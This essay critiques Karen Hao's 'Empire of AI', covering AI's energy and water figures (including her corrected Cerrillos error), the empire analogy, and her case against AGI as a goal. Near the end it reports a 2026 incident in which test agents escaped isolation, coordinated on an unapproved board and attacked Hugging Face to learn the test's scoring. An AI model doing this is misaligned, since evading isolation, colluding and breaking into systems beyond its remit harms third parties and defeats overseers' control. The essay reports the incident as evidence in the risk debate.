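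The number was also too high for the search itself. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google's researchers used full-size models throughout, but the researchers had searched with a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, calculated that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organization and 88 times too high for Google, whose search had emitted 3.2 metric tons, about 6% of one car's lifetime total. They also noted that researchers can reuse the result of a search, so it is wrong to count all of its emissions against each new model.

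Google had an interest in the lower figure, but it also had measurements that outsiders lacked. Hao's headline greatly exaggerated the emissions of the system it described. But Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tons, nearly twice the disputed estimate and about as much as ten cars emit over their lifetimes, so they did not show that large models were harmless.

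Andy Masley, a blogger who WIRED reported headed an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., thinks the comparison with cars is misleading in any case. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, he argues that because hundreds of millions of people use a model, its emissions should be divided among them or compared with those of other mass products. This is the right way to judge one person's use of a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether total emissions are growing too fast. Masley quotes an estimate that training GPT-4 took 50 gigawatt-hours, about 39 times Patterson's figure for GPT-3.

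### Data centers in Arizona and Iowa

Hao reported in The Atlantic in 2024 that Microsoft had built two data centers west of Phoenix, planned seven more, and was spending over $10 billion a quarter on cloud computing. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How AI is Taking Water From the Desert*, Microsoft expected to evaporate more than 50 million gallons of drinking water a year for cooling. Phoenix had just had its hottest summer on record. A source told Hao that Microsoft had designed the Goodyear site for itself and OpenAI. Futurism noted that both companies declined to comment.

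Fifty million gallons is a small part of what the area uses. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), a critique of Hao's book, cites an estimate that all the data centers in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12% of the county's total water use. Golf courses there use 29 billion gallons.

Masley's own comparisons need checking too. "Empire of AI" cites an Associated Press report that Microsoft's data centers in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons, or 6% of the local district's water, in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Masley answered that this would water only 14 acres of corn, or 4% of an average Iowa farm. But he assumed that about 27,000 gallons covers an acre to a depth of a tenth of an inch, when it covers an acre to a full inch. The correct figure is about 140 acres, or 40% of a farm. That is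 still modest for agriculture, but it is fair to report the use of 6% of a district's supply during a drought.

### The Cerrillos error

The most serious error in the book concerns Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. In 2019 Google applied to build a data center there and stated in its filing that it could use 169 liters of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 liters a year. Hao had a government document, obtained through a freedom of information request, that gave the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 liters. She divided the first total by the second, got 1,045, and wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population.

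The document had the wrong unit. The figure was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters, so the true ratio was 1.045. Daily use per person shows the mistake. If 88,000 people used 5,097,946 liters a year, each would have 0.16 liters a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which is less than a glass of water. If they used that many cubic meters, each would have about 159 liters a day, which is a normal amount.

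Masley published the critique in November 2025, six months after the book came out. Hao replied in the comments that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the water utility whether it had confused liters with cubic meters, but the utility did not reply. Hao and her collaborator then asked Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute, who confirmed the number. Hao had suspected the actual error but relied on others' agreement when a single division would have settled the question. She also repeated the claim in at least one interview.

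On December 17, 2025, Hao (2025) published a correction, thanked Masley and took full responsibility. In the new sentence, she writes that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

She made a second correction on the same day. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027, an estimate from researchers at the University of California, Riverside. That range, equal to 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters, is for withdrawal, meaning all the water taken from a source. Consumption is the part that does not return to the source, and the researchers put it at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about a tenth as much. Most of the withdrawn water passes through power stations that supply the data centers and then flows back. The original paragraph also stressed that the servers need "potable—yes, potable"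 water, although by Masley's reading only about 4% of the total would be consumed in the data centers themselves. Hao's revised text replaces "consume" with "use" and explains that some of the water is used to generate electricity.

Masley praised the corrections and said they addressed his two main criticisms. His connection to effective altruism, which Hao criticizes in the book, does not affect whether the arithmetic was right.

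### How much water a data center really takes

Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 liters a second, which was the most Google could have drawn. Masley argues that companies ask for enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. Google had permission to draw the same maximum at The Dalles, in Oregon, and used about a fifth of it. At that rate, the Cerrillos data center would have taken just over 1 billion liters a year, a fifth of what the residents use.

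Masley rounded his estimate up to 1 million gallons (3.8 million liters) a day and gave the yearly total as 1.767 billion liters. The correct total is 1.387 billion. The local utility serves about 650,000 people in several municipalities and sells 54 billion liters a year, so the data center would have added about 2.6% to demand, not the 3% he reported. Even at the permitted maximum, it would have added only about 10%.

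Hao kept the maximum because the data center did not exist yet and researchers have not agreed on how much to discount such figures. She added that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, where it sought 48% more water for three data centers and cited climate change. Her sentence is now accurate, since it says "could". But the data center was unlikely to use the maximum, which comes to 3.9 million gallons a day. The Google data center that uses the most water, in Iowa, used 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, according to WIRED.

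They also differ over what to compare data centers with. Masley uses the water supply of a whole county or country, and says he has found no place in America where a data center's normal operation has harmed people's access to water. Hao writes about particular communities in a drought. The specialists WIRED interviewed partly supported both. Fengqi You of Cornell University saw no national crisis but expected big problems where water is already short. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, thought people exaggerate the harm, and doubted that water used at power stations should count, since few count it for other industries. He also said nobody could dismiss the problem without looking at each site.

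Estimates of the water used per chatbot prompt have fallen. In the July 2026 podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley said that the researcher behind the popular claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water per prompt now estimates that current models use about a thirtieth of that. Masley estimated that it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise a person's water use by 1%. Figures for particular sites are harder to get because companies often make local officials sign nondisclosure agreements. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, fought a newspaper in court for months to keep Google's water use secret.

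Google did not build either of the South American projects as planned. It halted the one in Cerrillos in 2024, after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Companies have still built or planned more than a dozen other data centers around Santiago. In Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to say how much water Google wanted. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued and won in March 2023, and the ministry disclosed that the figure was 2 million gallons a day, the amount 55,000 people use. Soon afterwards, salty water came out of taps in Montevideo, and thousands of people protested. By the end of the year, Google had switched to a cooling system that uses no water and cut the project to a third of its size. Masley calculated that the original design would probably have taken 0.3% of Montevideo's supply. At the full 2 million gallons a day, it would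 have taken 1.5%.

### Conquest or trade

Reviewers sympathetic to Hao have mostly accepted the comparison with empires. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment", though it found her plan for resisting the companies "a little rudimentary". Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, found the argument compelling, and strongest where Hao reported on particular places and people. But Deck felt it often gave way to office intrigue in San Francisco.

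Masley rejects the empire comparison. Hao's chapter on water describes torture and plunder under colonial rule and presents data centers as a continuation of them. Masley thinks Chile and Uruguay were making a simple trade, in which a company gets some water and the country gets an industry it can tax. Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale, defended data labeling similarly in 2019, telling Bloomberg that doing it in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw. Unlike colonial subjects, who could not decline the arrangement, Fuentes chose Appen and was grateful for it.

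Hao's reporting supports the reply that a trade is fair only if both sides know the terms and can refuse them. Uruguayans learned the terms only because Pena went to court. Venezuelans joined the platforms because they had almost no other income, and the platforms could then change the terms at will. These are good reasons to call the arrangements unfair but weaker reasons to call them colonial, because employers have always been able to exploit desperate people, including in their own countries. Chileans and Uruguayans also challenged the data centers in their own courts, and Google changed its plans. Hao has kept the comparison, and in August 2026 she was still discussing how to build "decolonial" AI in an interview with Mahale (2026), *The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local*.

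## Her case against AGI as a goal, and the replies

Hao begins by questioning why anyone should want AGI. In *AI Whistleblower*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, she asked why companies are building systems "duplicative of humans" when technology ought to help people flourish. She would rather they sped up drug discovery or improved health care. She thinks they avoid the question because the goal is vague and its believers treat it almost as a faith. She also blames effective altruism for shaping the debate, and fear of a future catastrophe for drawing attention away from harms that have already happened.

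### A goal without a definition

Hao said in a May 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push for Artificial Intelligence*, that the concept of AGI is "not one that's scientifically grounded." Democracy Now! ran the same remark in July 2026, apparently as a repeat.

Her reasons go back to 1956, when John McCarthy named the field "artificial intelligence" at a workshop at Dartmouth College. He had first tried "automata studies", and some colleagues disliked the new name because it tied their work to human intelligence, which nobody had defined. Scientists still disagree about what intelligence is, so nobody can say when a company has reproduced it. Hao argues that OpenAI therefore changes the definition to suit its audience. Altman tells Congress that AGI will cure cancer and end poverty, and tells customers that it will be a wonderful assistant. OpenAI's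 website describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft specified $100 billion in revenue. (The Information, which revealed that clause in 2024, gave it as profits.)

The first two of these are predictions about what AGI would do, and a system that met the website's definition might do both. The Microsoft clause is a better example because Microsoft's legal rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Since the restructuring of October 2025, a panel of outside experts has had to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Hao overstates the history, though, when she says that "every attempt" to quantify and rank intelligence had nefarious motives. Alfred Binet devised the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help.

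A vague term can also name a real danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, and Nate Soares published "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" in 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they think companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people at everything and that success would end life on Earth. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. Hao's point applies more strongly to promises and forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Rodriguez in September 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2029, but nobody can check that prediction without first agreeing on what counts as AGI.

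### Boomers and doomers

Hao calls people who expect AGI to bring abundance "boomers" and those who expect catastrophe "doomers", and describes both as quasi-religious movements. Her book includes scenes that support this. At two company retreats, according to The Nation (2025), Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. Hao told Big Think that she had taken talk of utopia and extinction for rhetoric until she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families within a couple of years. She compared them to the characters in "Dune" who sincerely believe a myth that someone invented for a purpose. In its own summary, the podcast The Diary of a CEO more crudely describes her as explaining why AGI is "a marketing scam".

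Hao thinks both camps, sincere or not, present AI as inevitable and so powerful that only a small group can be trusted with it. Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, compared AGI's role to that of Christianity in European colonialism, as a belief that justified expansion. Hao's example is OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2, which she now sees as the first clash between the two camps. The doomers led the project and wanted to advance quickly but release nothing, to give themselves time to make the model safe. To an outsider, this looks much like a company guarding an asset. Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of the AI industry, told 80,000 Hours that many people in the industry believe somebody will build AGI whatever anyone does. To someone who believes this, building it first can seem like the responsible choice.

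None of this settles whether the danger is real. The Argument's reviewer wrote that all that matters about Yudkowsky and Soares's book is whether its central claim is correct. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar reply to the novelist Cory Doctorow, who also suspects that companies invented the risk. A drug company may exaggerate a disease it hopes to treat, but the disease may still kill people. Altman may well have borrowed his warnings from Musk, as Hao says, since by her account he had until then talked mostly about engineered viruses. But Musk had been recommending a book on the subject by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had no AI company to promote.

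Her claim about control is hard to reconcile with what many doomers propose. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Since companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, that would shut down OpenAI's central project. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, at the risk of losing shares worth most of his family's wealth. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, told Clearer Thinking that whoever controlled a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and that this was a separate worry from extinction.

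Hao answers that good intentions don't change the effect. When doomers tell her that they now care about the environment too, she replies that by fixating on extinction they still give companies a reason to keep tight control of the technology. This is a fair criticism of people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic to build AGI more carefully than someone else would. It is much weaker against people who want nobody to build it, whom she also calls doomers. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected to talk of a single doomer movement for much the same reason. Asterisk reports that more mainstream safety organizations consider the chip limit impossible to implement, and that even people who expect a superintelligence to seek world domination disagree about whether humanity would die out.

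### Effective altruism's money and people

Effective altruism has well-documented links to the leading AI laboratories. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley helped govern one of the movement's main charities. Wealthy supporters of the movement also provided much of Anthropic's early funding.

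According to Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* concludes that by spreading the belief that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful, the doomers inspired the laboratories they now fear. Hao says some doomers admit to her that they set out to slow the technology but sped it up instead.

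Her argument here is strong as history, but it shows influence rather than control. Microsoft's first investment was more than 30 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, and Toner and McCauley could not make Altman's dismissal last a week. An idea also isn't false just because a philanthropist paid people to study it. Hao makes a related complaint about industry money when she says that if fossil fuel companies paid most climate scientists, nobody would trust the resulting picture of the climate. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, whoever paid for the research.

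### Present harms and future ones

Hao thinks discussion of AI causing human extinction takes up too much of the public's limited attention. She told Big Think that Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "not based on any scientific evidence" and had taken up coverage that should have gone to AI's effects on the environment, public health and the cost of living. Some people who want to build advanced AI agree with her about the evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, complain that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute.

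Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This counts against Hao's claim as it applies to the public. The experiments did not measure how legislators divide their limited time or how editors divide their limited space.

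People can also hold both concerns. Garrison Lovely's "Obsolete", reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), is about the industry's race to replace people and how to stop it. When Masley criticized Hao's book, she answered that most of his objections came from "philosophical differences" and that she had already set out her position in the book. She has not yet replied in detail to the argument that a catastrophe could be likely and bad enough to deserve attention alongside the harms she reports.

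### Scaling as a choice

Hao objects to AGI as a goal partly because of the resources companies use to pursue it. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, from 2023, she explained that when OpenAI hired Sutskever, researchers disagreed about whether they already had the techniques for advanced AI or still needed to invent them. Sutskever bet on larger models because he saw the brain as a large statistical model, and he once showed a conference a chart on which species with bigger brains were more intelligent. Hao calls his view of the brain a hypothesis that some scientists reject. When a podcast host asked her why the mechanism should matter if the products work, she answered that companies were using the hypothesis to justify taking more data, building more data centers and exploiting more labor.

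Since January 2019, Hao had been asking how long the approach would last. That month she published an analysis of the abstracts of 16,625 papers, all those in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, up to November 2018. Her word counts showed that terms from older systems, in which programmers wrote out rules and logic, had given way to terms from machine learning. Neural networks rose rapidly in popularity in the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, was growing quickly. A different technique had dominated almost every decade, so Hao suggested that the era of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might be ending.

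Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and helped invent deep learning, disagreed in an interview with her in November 2020. He said deep learning would be "able to do everything", but only after several conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. GPT-3, the biggest well-known model at the time, had 175 billion adjustable connections, and Hinton said the human brain has about 100 trillion.

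Hao often points to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, as an alternative. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out and shared publicly. It used far less computing power than a large language model, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The example is awkward in some ways, because DeepMind was founded to build AGI, Google funded the work, and AlphaFold relies on attention, a technique that language models also use. Hao was wrong to suggest on the podcast that systems for drug discovery have "nothing to do with" the statistical engines she criticizes.

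Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, suits her argument better. The couple she met there, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, wanted to transcribe decades of recordings of elders so that learners could use them. They explained the project to Māori communities and asked for volunteers. In ten days about 2,500 people read aloud some 310 hours of phrases, enough to train a speech recognizer that was 86% accurate. Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It lets others use them only for purposes that benefit Māori, and it has turned down companies that wanted to buy them. Hao discusses this kind of AI, built on consent and community ownership, in Untangled's *"Empire of AI" w/Karen Hao* (2025).

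Te Hiku started from free software that Mozilla had developed, so even this small project drew on a larger organization's work. The two cases show that a modest system can be enough when the task is narrow and people have gathered good data for it. They do not support Hao's broader claim on the podcast that research shows "the very same capabilities" are possible without the harm, because a narrow system such as a speech recognizer cannot also write software.

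In March 2021 Hao wrote about how ordinary people might resist the larger systems. Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues at Northwestern University had described three kinds of "data leverage", in which users withhold or delete their data, feed a company misleading data, or give useful data to a competitor. Millions of people had just left WhatsApp for rivals such as Signal over a new privacy policy, and Facebook had delayed the change. Hao returns to the idea in her later advice. For instance, she praises artists who invisibly alter their images so that models trained on them get worse.

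### What 2026 changed

The suggestion that deep learning might fade has not held up. Neural networks still dominate in 2026 and have gone well beyond what most of their critics expected. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hao's 2019 analysis was right about the rise of reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train models to reason. But Hinton's forecast that progress would need both new ideas and greater scale looks better than hers. Late in 2025 she told Big Think that the release of GPT-5 had increased public doubts about whether OpenAI was still making real advances, though it plainly was.

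Some forms of data leverage are weaker too. A company can train a model to prove theorems or write code by having a computer check its answers. Users don't supply the data for this training, so they can't withhold it.

These results make it much harder to dismiss AGI as a fantasy that companies invented to raise money, even though it may still lack an agreed test. They don't show that scaling was the only possible route, because nobody spent comparable sums on another.

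An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, bears on Hao's dismissal of existential risk. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the company in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. In September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a call by Dario Amodei to slow development. Will Douglas Heaven (2026) was suspicious of this call in *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn*. He thought the attack came from badly trained models rather than overly intelligent ones, and that a slowdown would mainly give the companies time to fix problems of their own making.

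Hao might say the same, but bad training is what many AI safety researchers fear. They worry that a capable system will pursue whatever its training happened to reward, and nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident is far less serious than human extinction, but it is the kind of evidence that Hao said was missing.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not answer her questions about who decides and who is harmed, because it does not raise a data worker's wages or give a town a say over its water. Jacobin's review of Lovely describes a man whose colleagues used to depend on him for hard technical problems. Claude now solves them in minutes, and he minds feeling interchangeable. Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners raised a similar objection in September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said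 that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that the companies' race to solve these problems harms the field. In *Too early to tell*, a review of Hao's book, Dessewffy shares her concern about the industry's direction but thinks the form AI will take is far from certain.

### China, Stargate and who should decide

In "The New AI Panic", published in The Atlantic in October 2023, Hao reported that the US Commerce Department was considering adding export controls on the most powerful general-purpose models to its existing controls on chips. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several policy institutes had recently proposed special rules for such "frontier models" because of what future ones might do. Hao thought controls based on hypothetical dangers would worsen the rivalry with China and make research more secretive, while doing little about the harm existing systems cause.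 The Biden administration restricted exports of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Hao thinks American companies invoke competition with China to avoid regulation at home. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that this argument had produced only "more authoritarianism in the world". On the 2026 podcast, the host suggested that whichever civilization used AI to speed up its research would become superior. Hao replied that people who profit from this prediction were the ones making it. Their profit motive is a reason to check the prediction, and the case for it is stronger now that AI does original research. Both countries might still be better off racing less, which many doomers also believe. In Kokotajlo's forecast "AI 2027", competition between the United States and China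 pushes developers into building an AI that takes over.

Hao worries more about the government's partnership with the AI industry than about the government's rules for it. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. OpenAI then began offering foreign governments help with what it called "democratic AI". Hao compares the arrangement to the British crown's support for the East India Company, which gained economic power in India, then political power, until the state took over what the company had won. She told Hendrix that the company had ruled for a couple of hundred years, but it ruled for about one century, from 1757 to 1858. The company also had its own army, whereas OpenAI depends on governments for permits and power lines.

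Hao finds it logical that OpenAI restructured once the nonprofit got in its way. She also objects to how the company treated opponents of the change. It served legal papers on the head of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, demanding all his communications that might involve Musk. According to Hao, Musk had not funded any of the groups OpenAI suspected.

Hao used to recommend federal regulation as a remedy, but by May 2025 she had given up on Washington and told Hendrix that change would have to come from below. Companies need data, labor, land, energy and water, and people can refuse or bargain over each of these, as Hollywood's writers did by striking. Later that year she was more hopeful, citing dozens of communities that had blocked or reshaped data centers, and lawsuits by artists and by families who blamed chatbots for mental harm. Mahale reports in *Karen Hao on how the imperial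 myth of AI’s inevitability* that she has since helped create the AI Resist List, a collection of such campaigns.

In March 2026 she went further and called for breaking up the "empires of AI". Local protests can't do that, so she would need the federal government after all. A breakup might also produce more competitors and a faster race. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the interviewer raised a different objection with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, suggesting that heavy regulation concentrates power in well-connected firms. Krueger and like-minded activists think superintelligence would be too dangerous to treat as just another new technology. Hao wants the companies restrained because of what they already do, but she and the safety activists have sometimes taken the same side. She condemned OpenAI's treatment of the Midas Project, which works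 mainly on holding AI companies to their safety promises.
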